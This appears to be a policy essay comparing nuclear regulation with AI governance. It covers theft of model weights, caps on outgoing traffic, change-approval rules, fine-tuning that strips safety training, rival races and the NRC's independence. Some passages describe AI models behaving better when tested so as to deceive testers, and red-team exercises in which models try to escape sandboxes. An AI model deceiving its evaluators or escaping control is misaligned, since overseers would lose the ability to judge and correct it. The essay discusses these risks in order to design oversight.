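A developer that runs a model on its own computers sells answers and keeps the weights, much as a power company sells electricity and keeps the reactor. The comparison fails when somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of a Foreign Affairs essay, says that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, while inspectors can trace and count the materials for a bomb.

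The amounts involved are small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in

8×10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. An order to stop would then reach only the developer's own copy.

The usual reply is that training a frontier model still takes chips, electricity and large buildings. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Brundage thinks the supply of chips is easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. This argument is good for new models but weaker for existing ones, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. MIRI's draft treaty would leave up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and their combined 1.28 terabytes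 of memory is enough to hold the stolen model. Smuggling weakens the reply further. American prosecutors have charged several groups with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China.

The most useful limits apply before the weights leave the developer's computers. If a developer capped outgoing traffic from those computers at 10 megabits a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days, and a monitor would have time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic for this reason. The developer would also need physical security, because the cap would not stop an employee from carrying out a drive. Publishing the weights is a separate decision that nobody can reverse, and a licence could require approval for it even where routine training needed none.

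Commercial pressure works against such control. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts AI with the American military's practice of "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. Access tiers reduce this conflict only for models that a company hosts.

### Changes after approval

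Reactors change too, and under 10 CFR 50.59 an operator may alter its plant without the NRC's approval if the change meets eight criteria and does not alter the technical specifications. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or make a new type of accident possible. The operator keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

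This rule depends on the operator's judgement. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators in 2010 and 2011 with a new design, largely under 50.59. Tubes in the new generators vibrated and wore out much faster than expected. One leaked in January 2012, and the owner closed the plant permanently the next year.

Medical regulation has a version of operating limits for products that keep learning. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the FDA's predetermined change control plans, under which a maker gets advance approval for specified ways its device may change. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Most do one narrow task, and none was a generative system, so nobody has shown that the method works for a general model.

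A developer could agree in advance on which changes it may make without further approval. It might only have to record a fix to an interface. A new tool, a tenfold increase in reasoning time or further training on cybersecurity would require new tests, because each could add abilities that the original approval did not cover. The developer's records would show whether it had followed the agreement.

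Customers are a harder problem because they can also change how a model behaves, while electricity customers can't alter a reactor's core. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, paying less than 20 cents to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That model is now obsolete, and a company can inspect what customers send to such a service, but nobody inspects the further training people do on published weights.

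### A hazard that adapts

A capable AI model may behave better when it is being tested, which a reactor's coolant or pumps do not do, so passing a test is weaker evidence for a model than for a pump. The nearest case in ordinary industries is fraud by the manufacturer. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators responded by testing cars on the road. An AI model could deceive its testers even if nobody at the company planned it.

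Rost compares six arrangements, from oversight of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Trade secrecy is the main obstacle to overseeing simple systems, and disclosure removes it, but he argues that a regulator with the weights and training logs of one of the most capable models may still be unable to judge it. Powers to correct or halt a system from outside seem to weaken less as systems become more capable, and depend more on how well the institution works. Rost rated the cases alone, and he warns that the newest institutions also oversee the most capable systems, so he cannot tell whether the weakness comes from the institutions being new or the systems being capable.

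If he is right, cut-offs and permissions would remain useful after evaluations had become unreliable. Nuclear plant security provides a regulatory model for this as well. The NRC defines the attackers that a power station must be able to defeat. At least every three years, a mock force tries to reach the equipment that protects the core, and the guards cannot assume that the attackers will behave as they did last time.

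For a model that might work against its controls, these exercises are a better guide than the pressure trip. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes. But a new generation of AI may be much better at finding weaknesses than the one that tested the defences, so each new model would need its own exercise before it gained wider access. Running the exercises every three years would be far too infrequent.

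### Rivals and other states

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, restrained only by money and physics. A power company has much less reason to race, because it cannot win the national electricity market by running a reactor slightly hotter.

Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the companies and the two superpowers to players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would be safer if all slowed down, but each fears that the others will cheat. The invented payoffs below show what one developer gains from keeping or ignoring a limit.

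| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival ignores the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | 3 | 0 |
| Developer ignores it | 5 | 1 |

The developer gains more by ignoring the limit whatever the rival does, so both ignore it and get 1 each instead of 3. If a regulator imposes an expected penalty of 2.5 for ignoring the limit, the lower row becomes 2.5 and −1.5, and keeping the limit is better in both cases. A national licence can change the payoffs this way for companies in one country, but no authority can reliably do so for the United States and China.

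The IAEA's record shows how much inspection can achieve without such an authority. The agency aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, within about a month if the material could go straight into a weapon. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Afina and Lewis consider the safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, but accept that they did not reverse North Korea's programme.

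On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined within ten days. Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but takes the bombing as proof that trusted inspectors are not enough. He also compares "breakout times", the time a state needs to build a weapon once it decides to. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year. For AI, he thinks some dangerous changes might take hours or even seconds, though others may take months. Inspectors could monitor the ten largest data centres but might not notice that a company had switched off a safeguard to speed up its research.

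The Foreign Affairs essay argues that admirers of nuclear diplomacy give its institutions too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs partly because of cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* agrees that rules could not stop a determined country, but notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while nearly every other invention of the period spread around the world. Imperfect controls may still be worth having. However, a single evasion matters more with AI if it produces a file that others can copy.

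Hatz's review cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that rival countries need more trust to share complex nuclear safety technologies than simple ones, because explaining complex technology can expose secrets. AI developers might therefore exchange a simple rule, such as a maximum response time, long before they show each other their monitoring systems.

A government can still regulate its own developers first. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider governing AI at home the harder and more urgent task. If strict rules in one country shifted frontier work to another, they would improve safety less. That risk is smaller while American companies lead and few countries have enough advanced chips, but it gives each government a reason to keep its rules loose.

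### The cost and independence of the nuclear regulator

Anyone proposing an AI regulator modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to address how slow and expensive NRC approval can be. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work preparing its first design for approval. The NRC's technical review then took more than three years. AI developers now release several generations of models in that time.

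Regulation is only part of the reason nuclear plants are expensive. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and others found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only some of the rise. Poor productivity on building sites also added to costs. Delay can still do harm if it keeps a useful technology from people or leaves them with a more dangerous one. A count of accidents at operating reactors does not include that harm.

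Regulators can also become too close to an industry. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the same agency promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and a parliamentary commission concluded after Fukushima that the industry had captured the regulator. The proposed FRONTIER Act risks a similar conflict because it would give emergency powers over AI to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American business.

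The NRC has lost some independence since 2025. An executive order that February required independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review. A second order, in May, criticized the NRC for guarding against remote risks without weighing the downsides of its caution. It directed the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its basic radiation standards, cut staff and rewrite its regulations. The government wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

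In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. The law that created the agency allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he had been given no cause. A commissioner who can be fired over an unwelcome decision will find it harder to keep a plant shut. Supporters of the changes argue, with some merit, that elected officials should control regulators and that the agency was too slow.

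These changes alone do not alter the pressure limit at any working reactor, because that limit stays in the plant's licence until somebody amends it. An AI limit would need the same protection. If Congress left the conditions for a restart entirely to officials, a new administration could waive them without changing the law.
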